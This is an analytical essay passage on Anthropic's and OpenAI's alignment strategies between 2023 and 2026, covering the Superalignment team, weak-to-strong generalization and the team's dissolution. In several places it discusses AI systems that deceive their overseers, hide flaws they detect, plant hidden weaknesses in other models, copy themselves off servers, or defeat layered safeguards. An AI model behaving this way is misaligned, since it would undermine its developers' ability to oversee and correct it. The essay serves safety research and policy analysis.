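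Anthropic hoped to develop such a check through mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer neural networks into algorithms people can understand. Researchers could then inspect a model the way programmers review code, and look for deception directly. Anthropic called this "a big, risky bet". It thought telling the best case from the worst was nearly impossible by other means but "merely very difficult" with interpretability.

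Anthropic had some early results to support its bet on interpretability. Before joining the company, some of its researchers had found understandable circuits in models that process images. They later extended the approach to small language models and found a mechanism that seemed to explain much of these models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Large models are harder to understand, partly because of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Olah admitted that interpretability might well not succeed in time to matter.

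Anthropic's interpretability researchers studied models far weaker than early transformative AI, but they wanted to catch a failure that would come from a deceptive system able to pass every other test. This is some evidence that Anthropic took late danger seriously, but it is weak, because a deceptive system at about human level might also pass its developers' tests, and interpretability would be just as useful against it.

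### An alarm with no stated trigger

If the pessimistic scenario proved true, Anthropic promised to gather as much evidence as possible and sound the alarm, so that institutions could prevent anyone from developing dangerous AI. It expected the signs to be sudden and hard to spot, so it said people should always act as if they might be in a pessimistic or near-pessimistic scenario until they had sufficient evidence otherwise. It did not explain what evidence would be sufficient, or what result would make it sound the alarm.

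One LessWrong commenter thought this made the strategy impossible to argue with. Anthropic might have been taking every view seriously, but on a less charitable reading it had left itself enough "wiggle room" to justify building larger models whatever anyone said, because it could always appeal to a different scenario. The commenter also complained that Anthropic had said little about how the alarm would work and had made no binding commitments, even though a world where the alarm comes in time may differ only slightly from one where it comes too late.

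A tension in Anthropic's own account strengthens this objection. It wrote that in pessimistic scenarios, the failure of its safety techniques would be a key sign that the problem is insoluble. But it also wrote that in the worst of those scenarios, the techniques would appear to work until very powerful systems exist. The sign would then come too late, and researchers would have to find the problem some other way to raise the alarm.

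Olah answered that Anthropic's first goal for the most pessimistic scenarios was to recognize them. Besides interpretability, he suggested looking for attempts to deceive people by models that are not yet good at it, either small models or large ones early in training. Researchers could also deliberately supervise a weak model badly, see whether it becomes misaligned, and measure how the result changes with the model's ability and the strength of supervision. These experiments might provide a warning before a catastrophe, but Olah did not say which results would make Anthropic stop.

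In March 2023, Anthropic also planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to letting an independent organization evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. The plan led to its Responsible Scaling Policy later that year, which Anthropic rewrote in 2026. Outsiders can check such a commitment more easily than a belief about scenarios, because it specifies in advance what the company must do at a given level of capability.

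### Is building frontier models a bet on easy alignment?

Anthropic gave four reasons for doing safety research on frontier models, the most capable of their time. Serious problems might not appear in weaker systems. Some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI and having AI systems debate each other, work only on large models. Researchers need to see how methods behave as models grow. And if large models prove very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably have to come from them. Anthropic added that access to another company's models would not be enough, because interpretability and training experiments require a model whose internals researchers can inspect and change.

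Anthropic acknowledged that this approach could backfire if safety research sped up the deployment of dangerous technology. It cited its own restraint with Claude as evidence that it took the problem seriously. It trained the first version in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only when the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

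The commenter who complained about wiggle room was not satisfied. Building larger models quickly does little harm if alignment is close to automatic, but it is very risky if alignment is nearly impossible or deception appears abruptly. A company that builds them is therefore relying heavily on the easier scenarios, however widely it spreads its research. The commenter noted that language models had gone from almost no correct answers in three-digit addition to about 80% after a slight increase in size, and that nobody knew why. Anthropic could have paused to work out how abilities had emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4. In 2026, another commenter called this a missed opportunity, because newer improvements are vaguer than learning to add and so harder to trace.

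Another reader argued that the companies at the frontier will tend to underestimate the danger, even if companies as a whole do not. If several companies estimate how hard alignment is and each makes some error, those that err on the optimistic side will be the most willing to build.

Answering a related question about sudden jumps, an Anthropic employee agreed that a model's safety could change abruptly and would not rule out extremely abrupt changes, but tended to expect "a bit of continuity". Even the sudden improvements researchers had seen when comparing models of different sizes usually took about a tenfold increase in computing power. If that holds for dangerous abilities, a developer that increases computing power in smaller steps should get some warning. The whole strategy depends on such continuity, as Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky did, but the evidence for it comes from abilities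 like arithmetic, which a model has no reason to hide.

The invented example can be extended to include the risk from building frontier models. Suppose the research requires these models, but building them leads competing developers to deploy more hastily, which raises the chance of catastrophe by six percentage points in both the intermediate and the pessimistic scenario. The added risk would slightly outweigh the total benefit of the research. Anthropic must have thought the risk was smaller than this or the research was more valuable, or it had other reasons to build the models.

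Anthropic certainly had other possible reasons to build frontier models. In his notes on Anthropic's essay, Andy Matuschak objected that it didn't discuss incentives, though the company's founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to go faster. Frontier models bring in money and attract investors however hard alignment is, so the decision to build them is weak evidence of which scenario Anthropic considered likely. The case against building them doesn't depend on a high estimate of the difficulty either. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* (2025) gives at least a 60% chance that aligning superintelligence is really hard, but argues that even a 15% chance that it would require a pause of ten to thirty years is enough to make Anthropic's focus on racing seem crazy.

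### What remained of the portfolio in 2025 and 2026

Most of the research lines of 2023 continued. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025), who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, called for work on interpretability, scalable oversight, generalization and the deliberate creation of misaligned models for study. He also listed newer work, such as training models to report their own intentions honestly and automating alignment research. Jan Leike (2026), who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the company's scalable oversight researchers had spent much of 2025 on tasks whose results are hard to judge, without making much progress.

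Hubinger's list does not include process-oriented learning. This does not prove that Anthropic abandoned the method, but the omission is notable because the company had once suggested that training only with it might be the simplest way to avoid many of the dangers of advanced AI. Meanwhile, developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, much of which rewards results. Hubinger worried most about this kind of training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. In early 2024 he estimated a 20% to 25% chance that it would lead to catastrophic misalignment, and in late 2025 he thought developers had barely begun it. An AI that could run a company would be early transformative AI, so on his account misaligned goals could form at that stage, even if the system hid them until later.

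Both men thought current models were fairly well aligned and that the hard part had not yet begun. Leike called the existing work alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce. This makes Anthropic's 2023 warning more specific: the difficulty begins where human oversight fails. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that problems seem particularly likely when AI systems go from being less powerful than humans to more powerful, because they then have many more possible actions, including ways to deceive people. That transition begins around early transformative AI and could be well under way long before superintelligence.

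## OpenAI plans to solve superintelligence alignment in four years, 2023

In July 2023, four months after Anthropic published its essay, OpenAI chose a narrower strategy. It formed a team called Superalignment under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, who later moved to Anthropic. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence by July 2027. People would build an AI system that could do alignment research, and that system would work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. It dissolved the team in May 2024, amid a dispute over that promise, but the idea of using AI to do alignment research survived.

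### Where the idea came from

Leike had already proposed this in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which he wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and they thought finding one would be very difficult. So they set the easier goal of building a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and aligning it well enough to use its work.

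OpenAI's plan had three stages. It would train models with human feedback, as it already did, then train models to help people judge difficult work, and finally train models to do alignment research. The second stage had already produced some results. People found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they read a model's critical comments on them.

The three men expected a research system to be easier to align than a general-purpose one, because it would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields. Leike added in his blog post *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that it would not have to set its own goals, pursue them over long periods or remember anything from one task to the next. Such a system also would not compete with other companies' products, so OpenAI could accept training methods that made it safer but less efficient.

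OpenAI also listed ways the approach might fail. AI assistants could magnify small biases in the judgements they helped people make. If AI progress jumped suddenly, most lessons from existing models might stop being useful. And the least capable models that could help with alignment research "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned". In that case, people would have to solve much of the problem before AI could help. Yudkowsky had raised a similar objection two months earlier.

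### From a first AI researcher to superintelligence

The 2023 plan needed a model smart enough to do alignment research. Leike worked on aligning such a model, not building it, because he was sure that others would build one anyway. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he said OpenAI had tried to get useful alignment research from GPT-4 and found that it wasn't smart enough.

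To align the model, the team first needed a training signal for work that people find hard to judge. Part of the signal would come from scalable oversight. If a model writes a program, a second model can point out a possible bug, which a person can usually confirm more easily than find. The person and the second model can then supervise a model on harder tasks, and that model can become the next assistant. The rest would come from generalization, where people would train the model on tasks they can judge and try to control how it behaves on tasks they can't.

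Leike proposed a way to measure whether an assistant withholds information. Researchers make a subtly flawed version of a good answer and train a copy of the model to tell the two apart. They then ask the model to critique the flawed version and measure how often it mentions the flaw. If the trained copy detects 90% of the flaws but the critiques mention only 60%, the model can detect many flaws that it does not report. Leike had found a surprisingly small gap in OpenAI's models, but he worried that it did not shrink as the models grew larger.

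The team would then validate the model's alignment by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Leike wanted to keep these checks out of training so they would give independent evidence of whether a model was aligned or only pretending to be. One project had used GPT-4 to explain what each neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 responds to, but most of the explanations were poor. Leike thought interpretability could be very useful but was neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment, while Anthropic was relying on it much more heavily.

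Finally, the team would stress test the whole process by training misaligned models and seeing whether its methods caught them. Leike wanted to give these models harmless aims, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase. He would not train one to copy itself out of OpenAI's computers, because it might succeed. The tests were meant to show how much help a model would need to lie consistently and pass every check. If it needed very little, the checks would be inadequate.

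Once OpenAI trusted the automated researcher, it would run many copies of it on large amounts of computing power. Leike expected AI to take over the work task by task rather than one employee at a time. The remaining human work would limit the gains. If people still had to do 1% of the work, the same staff could produce about a hundred times as much research, and if they had to do 0.1%, about a thousand times as much.

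The first automated researcher would start by working on how to align a somewhat more capable version of itself, rather than by designing a superintelligence. That version would then do the same for its successor. Leike expected the final methods to look very different from those of 2023, and he hoped some would come with mathematical guarantees. He also thought it reasonably likely that AI would improve very fast once it could help improve itself. Automated researchers might then have to do the equivalent of thousands of years of work each week to keep up.

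The team planned backwards from mid-2027. It aimed to know which techniques it needed by mid-2025 and to have mostly finished the automated researcher by mid-2026, which left a year to use it. If no model was capable enough by then, Leike said, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. If the models were ready but the alignment methods were not, OpenAI would have to tell the public that it had missed its goal.

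### Superintelligence as the threat, human-level AI as the work

OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. But its team set out to align a system that was only "roughly human-level". Leike told Filan that this system was an "instrumental goal", which the team was pursuing because nobody yet knew how to align a superintelligence.

Leike thought direct work on superintelligence would achieve almost nothing (a low b in the first section's model) and hoped that work on early systems would remove much of the late risk (a high s). Given those views, we can't infer p, the share of the risk that is early, from his choice of work.

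OpenAI's choice to name its team after superintelligence rather than human-level AI seems more informative. It shows that OpenAI took the risk from superintelligence seriously, but not that it expected risk to peak at that stage. In a footnote, OpenAI explained that it had chosen "the more difficult target" because it was very uncertain how fast the technology would develop over the next few years. Someone who thought human-level systems were the greatest danger, but did not know how long AI would stay at that level, could have made the same choice.

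Leike also feared failures that could happen much earlier. The automated researcher might lie to its developers, copy itself to outside computers, or recommend alignment methods that would give AI systems more power if people adopted them. He worried about commercial pressure too. In his example, a company has a model that is probably aligned, but a few experts still have doubts, and every week of delay costs a billion dollars. The experts ask for more time but find nothing conclusive, and the pressure grows. A system that could do much of the economy's work might well earn a billion dollars a week, so this could happen with early transformative AI.

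In 2023, OpenAI seems to have had more people aligning its current models than working on superintelligence alignment, but for reasons that had little to do with when it expected risk to peak. The Superalignment team had about 20 people, and Leike did not expect it to exceed a hundred. He thought more than a hundred people elsewhere in the company, perhaps hundreds, were working to align its current models, which had become a large project after ChatGPT's success. Their work improved a product that OpenAI sold, so even a company with no view about catastrophe would have had reason to do it.

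OpenAI's promise of computing power cost more. Leike believed it was the largest single investment anyone had made in alignment, and possibly larger than all the others combined. But OpenAI had promised only a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, including orders already placed. If its computing power had grown fivefold by 2027, the promised amount would have been 4% of the new total. The promise also does not indicate whether OpenAI expected misalignment risk to peak early or late, because the team would use the same computers to align the first automated researcher and to run it.

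### Can a weak supervisor train a stronger model?

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which the team published in December 2023, examines what happens when a supervisor is less capable than the model it trains. Since nobody had a superhuman model, the team used a weak AI model in place of the human supervisor and a strong one in place of the superhuman system.

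The strong model might learn to copy its supervisor's mistakes. But a model that can write complicated code can probably also judge, to some extent, whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor would then only need to draw out that existing ability, rather than teach the model something new.

The experiment had three steps. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some errors. They then trained a large model on those flawed labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the best performance they could expect from it, which they called the ceiling. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

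(weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of the answers right, the large model that learned from it gets 80%, and the ceiling is 90%. The large model has recovered (80 − 60)/(90 − 60), or two thirds, of the gap. A score of zero means it does no better than its supervisor, and a score of one means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. Burns and colleagues gave them three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language benchmarks with two possible answers to each question, on subjects such as ethics and common sense. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best first move. The third was predicting which of several answers people preferred, based on OpenAI's own data for training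 ChatGPT. A model that does this is called a reward model, and RLHF uses it to train the assistant.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Method that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest supervisors, and sometimes more than 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
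| ChatGPT preferences | About 10%, and almost never more than 20% | Training the student on the conversations first, without the preferences |

The student model almost always did better than its supervisor. The largest improvement came on the language benchmarks, from rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which let it depart from labels that were probably wrong. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. But the method did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small, and no method worked well on all three tasks.

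The ChatGPT preference results matter most for the plan because that task was closest to real alignment training. Training first on the conversations added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, but most of the gap remained. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF in its existing form would probably work poorly on superhuman models.

The chess result was a small test of the plan's last step, in which each AI system helps align a more capable one. A weak model trained a slightly larger one, which trained an even larger one, and the final model did better than it would have if the weak model had trained it directly. But the same procedure produced only small gains on the language benchmarks and none on the preference data.

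The researchers also saw strong models learn their supervisors' errors. On the preference data, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have helped, but finding that point requires the correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman model would not have.

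### How the experiment differs from the real problem

Burns and colleagues named two main differences between their experiment and the supervision of superhuman AI, and both could have made the results look too good. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, since they learn from so much human writing. A superhuman model could therefore learn to give the answer a person would give instead of the true one. The models in the experiment had no such practice at imitating their smaller supervisors, and larger models copied the supervisors' errors less often than smaller models did.

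The researchers tested how much this mattered by adding the weak model's answer to each question, which made imitation trivial. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from about 80% to about 5% when they rewarded confidence. This is an extreme case, because a real supervisor would not write its answer into the question. But a model that could predict human judgements almost perfectly could imitate them almost as easily, so high scores on the ordinary benchmarks are weak evidence about superhuman AI.

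The other difference is that the strong models had already read a great deal of human-level work on similar tasks. A superhuman model would have no superhuman writing to learn from, so its best abilities might be harder to bring out. The researchers tested this with images, using AlexNet, an early image-recognition system, to supervise newer models that had learned from pictures without labels. The newer models still recovered about half the gap, which suggests that the effect does not depend entirely on having seen people do the task.

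Burns and colleagues said their work's role in the wider plan was to help align the first model that could automate alignment research. They expected that model to be superhuman in some important ways already, so their research concerns early transformative AI, even though they presented it as a study of superhuman systems. They assumed that the model would need to be only moderately superhuman, that AI would then stay near that level long enough for people to use it, and that models would not be deceptive right after their initial training. They did not claim that these assumptions were true, and wanted researchers to test them. Their experiment could not test them because none of its models was deceptive.

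*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) examined the same setup mathematically and with further experiments. It traces the main limits to the weak supervisor's quality and the training objective, and confirms that too much training on weak labels does harm. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong model can outperform its weak teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. If the supervisor's quality is one of the main limits, OpenAI's plan would have needed better oversight as well as generalization.

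### Can people check alignment research done by AI?

The plan depended on people being able to tell good alignment research from the plausible but mistaken work that Wentworth calls "slop". Like Christiano, Leike thought that judging research is much easier than producing it.

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* argues that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many fields. Most people can choose a good smartphone, but very few can build one. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play well. In computer science, many problems have solutions that are hard to find but quick to check.

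His best evidence about research came from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it usually takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees judged the same papers separately, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have agreed 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since both committees can miss the same mistake. Leike accepted that academic review is noisy and that his examples did not prove the point for alignment research. He added that if nobody can judge alignment research, the field is in trouble even without AI, because a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else. This is a fair point, but people have more experience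 with the mistakes human researchers make than with those an AI might make.

Leike also named cases in which checking work may be harder than creating it. One is work whose creator wants to deceive the checker. For example, an AI system could plant a hidden weakness in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it. Another is code that is too dangerous to run. Reviewers who can only read it may find it easier to write their own version than to be sure the original contains no trap.

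These exceptions are serious for the plan because the automated researcher might be misaligned. Reviewers have a reasonable chance of catching its honest errors, though Wentworth doubts even this. Leike's examples of phones and football give little reason to expect that reviewers would catch deliberate attempts to mislead them. If the researcher is deceptive, the plan depends on the validation methods to expose the deception before anyone relies on the research.

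Filan raised a related worry about AI assistants that help people review other AI systems. Since people decide which critiques are good, they might train an assistant to write critiques that merely sound good, then use it to train the next assistant, and the error would persist. Leike called this a valid and important concern. He proposed to measure it by training a deceptive model and seeing whether the reviewers and their assistants caught it. In OpenAI's early experience, critiques of summaries had worked well, but people who could not program did not know what questions to ask when they used AI assistance to look for problems in code.

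### Aligning only the next model

Leike also argued that people only have to align a system about as clever as they are, which can then help align the next one, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Filan questioned whether this was easier, because a good automated researcher would have to be creative, make plans and understand misalignment very well, and might already be dangerous. He asked what problems would be left for it to solve if people could align it.

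Leike thought a superintelligence would differ from an automated alignment researcher in many ways. It would have a far wider range of tasks, and people would need much more confidence that it was safe. He also thought the automated researcher would not need long-term goals. OpenAI could give it small tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, and judge each answer separately. Filan replied that this was hard to reconcile with automating 99.9% of alignment research, because choosing the right experiment requires a view of the whole project. Leike said that people could put the wider goal in the instructions without training the model to pursue it for years. It was an open question whether a system could do excellent research this way, and he admitted that training on final results might prove more effective.

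In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for committing serious resources but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan. He did not see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier rather than harder.

A chain of hand-offs has many chances to fail. If each system has a 95% chance of aligning its successor properly, and the chances are independent, the chance that ten hand-offs all succeed is only about 60%. MIRI had looked for a proof that trust could pass along such a chain indefinitely. Leike had no such proof, and hoped that each new system would be better than the last at checking its successor. The chance of success at each hand-off would then rise along the chain, though it would fall if each system was harder to check than the one before.

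The automated researcher could also speed up the arrival of more dangerous systems, because much of alignment research resembles ordinary AI research. Leike replied that training a new model takes months, during which people could use the existing one. He also argued that alignment would gain more from automation because fewer people worked on it. This is true if both fields gain the same number of automated researchers. A field of 100 people and a field of 1,000 would be almost equal in size if each added 10,000. But if automation instead makes everyone in both fields ten times as productive, the smaller field would still do only a tenth as much research as the larger one.

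Leike told Filan there was an 85% chance that some version of the approach would align superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier. A play-money prediction market gave the team a 15% chance, but its question included the four-year deadline. Leike's estimate was about what research could achieve, so it doesn't indicate when he thought the risk would peak.

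## OpenAI dissolves the team and turns to learning from deployment, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI gave the Superalignment team four years but dissolved it after ten months. In May 2024 both its leaders resigned, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other work. By March 2025 the company was describing a different approach to safety, in which developers learn to make the next system safe by releasing the current one. OpenAI may have changed its approach because it had lost interest in superintelligence, and perhaps because it had come to expect risk to peak earlier. But its products were also competing for its chips, and a power struggle had changed who made the decisions, which could explain the change too.

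### The missing computing power

OpenAI had promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Fortune reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) that the team never received anything close to this. About half a dozen unnamed people who knew the team's work said it got a far smaller share through the company's ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

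Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra capacity, which OpenAI called "flex" compute. The sources said leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Vice president of research Bob McGrew delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

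Kahn also reported that nobody told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% of the July 2023 capacity in each of the four years, or 5% a year. It could also have meant 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the promised amount in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little in its first year and still kept its promise. A slow start would have suited the team's plan, which left the heaviest use of automated researchers until the final year.

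The refused requests are harder to excuse this way, because the team had projects that needed chips at the time and OpenAI's leaders preferred to use the chips for something else. The evidence for the refusals comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may have been loyal to the team, and OpenAI did not give its side. But Leike wrote under his own name that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

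Five of the sources said the team had more trouble getting computing power after November 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. OpenAI's staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat. He never came back to work, though he did not formally leave until May 2024. The sources thought he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to get it computing power. One source disagreed about the timing, saying the shortage had existed from the start.

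Both accounts could be partly true, since an early shortage could have worsened. If the team was well supplied until November, its decline had a lot to do with Sutskever's loss of influence. But if it was short of chips from the beginning, OpenAI's announcement was a poor guide to its priorities even in July 2023.

### What Leike and Altman disagreed about

When Sutskever left, he said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". Leike resigned a few days later and was much more critical. In posts reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), he wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

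Leike's complaint was partly about systems that OpenAI would build soon. He wanted the company to put more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. This fits his earlier plan, because the first automated alignment researcher would have been one of those models. The dispute was therefore not simply about whether to worry about superintelligence or the present.

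Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and replied that safety work had to keep up with "the stakes of each new model". They called for rigorous testing, strong security and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn read this as a move away from theoretical work on future models and toward testing the ones in development. The emphasis did change, though "theoretical" is an odd description of the Superalignment team, whose best-known result was a large experiment. Leike's team had tried to find out what would happen when people could no longer judge a model's work, and tests of models whose work people can still judge may not answer that question.

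OpenAI said it had folded the team into its wider research arm. Aaron Holmes of The Information, a technology news site, considered the case for this in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. OpenAI had said in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute to aligning superintelligence. It later wrote in *Hello World*, a post introducing its alignment research blog, that it still had dedicated alignment and safety teams but that many others shared the work.

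The merger makes more sense the more closely the problems of superintelligence resemble those of current models. If they are much the same, alignment researchers will probably learn most by working alongside the people who train each new model. But if the problems change once human oversight fails, someone needs time and computing power to study questions that don't arise with current products, and researchers on product teams will nearly always have more urgent work.

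### AGI as one point in a series

In March 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single moment, when systems that solved toy problems would suddenly become able to change the world. It now saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness".

OpenAI drew opposite safety lessons from these two views. If AGI arrives in a sudden jump, people can only practise for it beforehand, so developers should treat present systems as more dangerous than they look. OpenAI had done this with GPT-2, a language model it at first declined to release for fear of misuse. If progress is continuous, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, so OpenAI argued that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". It called its method iterative deployment, which means releasing a series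 of gradually stronger models, watching how people use and misuse them, and giving society time to adapt.

In September 2026, Brockman described the same change of mind in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI's founders had imagined a point that everyone would agree was AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought most people's threshold would fall around the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, or perhaps the model just before or after it.

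OpenAI did not say when it adopted the continuous view. Its example of the old approach dates from 2019, and it released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months before it created the Superalignment team. So OpenAI may have believed in gradual progress while it was promising a fifth of its computing power to aligning superintelligence. Leike's plan also depended on fairly gradual progress. A belief in gradual progress therefore does little to explain why OpenAI closed the team.

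### What gradual progress implies about the peak

Risk can peak at any point in a continuous series of AI systems. Suppose capability grows smoothly over six generations. The first carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each later generation would be twice as dangerous as the one before if developers learned nothing. If the lessons from each generation remove 60% of the danger from the next, the risk falls by a fifth each time (2 × 0.4 = 0.8), so it peaks in the first generation and drops to about 0.3% by the sixth. If the lessons remove only 40%, the risk rises by a fifth each time (2 × 0.6 = 1.2) and peaks in the sixth generation at about 2.5%.

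The outcome depends on whether developers learn faster than the problem gets harder. Continuity makes this more likely, since lessons from one system are more useful if the next is similar. It also weakens one argument for a late peak, MIRI's claim that methods which work on weaker systems will suddenly break. But a method can also fail gradually. Human reviewers might miss slightly more of each new model's mistakes until they caught almost none, and a company that relied on their reports would see little sign of trouble.

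OpenAI also wrote that it would mitigate each risk "according to its impact and how much we can affect it today". This rule is nearly the same as the first section's model, so a company that follows it may choose early work without expecting risk to peak early.

The same rule could have justified the Superalignment team. OpenAI's planning had changed more clearly. Leike's team had planned backwards from mid-2027, but in 2025 OpenAI wrote that it would take incremental steps and keep measuring and testing, instead of "working backward from hypothetical end states".

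Even so, OpenAI still wanted alignment methods that improve as models become more intelligent, especially for models more intelligent than people. It reported some progress, such as using its o1 model's reasoning to improve that model's own alignment, and was looking for ways to improve alignment by using more computing power. It believed that greater intelligence could help align superintelligence but admitted that this was "not yet proven". It also warned against assuming that current training methods would produce aligned systems by default, and called lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive. These doubts are consistent with OpenAI still thinking that the late danger was serious.

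The company's other main safeguard was defence in depth, which means using several protections so that a failure causes harm only if it gets past all of them. If three protections each miss one failure in ten, and they fail independently, only one failure in a thousand will get through. Protections are less likely to fail independently against a misaligned model, because a model that can deceive its overseers might use that ability to defeat several of them. OpenAI also said that if a model became too risky for general release, it might limit access to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed but not the model itself.

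In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the statement strong given its assumptions but disputes several of them. A MIRI researcher, writing in a personal capacity in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, welcomes the statement's publication but objects to both the strategy and how OpenAI communicated it.

OpenAI sells AI, so it has an interest in believing that deployment makes AI safer. This part of the statement is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would have believed without customers. Brockman's account of ChatGPT also shows that companies can release models early for ordinary business reasons. GPT-4 had already finished training, and before it came out he wanted to use ChatGPT to prove that OpenAI's infrastructure could serve a language model to the public. OpenAI launched GPT-4 about six months after finishing it. Releasing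 a weaker model first probably did teach the company something about safety, but it would have made engineering sense even if the company had never considered misalignment.

### The teams that came after

In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team when the team's senior adviser, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage had worked on the effects of language models and AI agents on society, the regulation of frontier AI, and the governance of computing power, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*. OpenAI put the team's economists under its new chief economist and divided the other staff among existing teams. This suggests that OpenAI did not close the Superalignment team because it had come to expect an early peak in risk, since it would then probably have expanded its work on the first transformative systems.

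Brundage left partly because he wanted more freedom to publish, according to Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues*. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him, left soon afterwards. In May 2026, she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that she had not seen opportunities at the company to do the work she wanted. According to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, she thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that kind of work. She also agreed under cross-examination that OpenAI needed large amounts of computing power to develop commercial products.

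Within six months, OpenAI closed one team working on superintelligence and another on the arrival of AGI. A changed forecast of when risk would peak would explain one closure but not both. The loss of the teams' leaders, a general preference for spreading safety work across the company, and commercial pressure all fit the two closures better. The work may have continued elsewhere in OpenAI, but outsiders cannot tell how much did.

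OpenAI created a third team, Mission Alignment, in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam and disbanded it in early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that its seven employees moved to other teams and Achiam became the company's "chief futurist". Despite its name, the team had mainly explained OpenAI's mission to employees and the public, according to Data Phoenix, an AI news site. Its closure therefore provides almost no evidence about OpenAI's technical work on misalignment or when the company expected risk to peak.

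### Whose belief does a strategy reveal?

Sutskever and Leike had led the same team with the same plan but made different choices after leaving. Leike joined Anthropic, which sells frontier models, and kept working on scalable oversight. In June 2024 Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to build a safe superintelligence as its only product and sell nothing before then.

Sutskever's plan to build the most capable systems without selling earlier products does not show that he thought those systems carried most of the risk. It is better evidence of his view of deployment. His new company would avoid the commercial pressure that Leike had complained about, but it would also give up whatever a developer can learn from millions of users. That choice makes sense for someone who thinks those lessons are of little use for superintelligence, or not worth the distraction and haste.

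His stated confidence in OpenAI is weak evidence too. Kahn reported that under OpenAI's separation agreements, departing employees could lose their vested equity if they criticized the company. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork. Leike criticized OpenAI anyway, so his statement is more informative.

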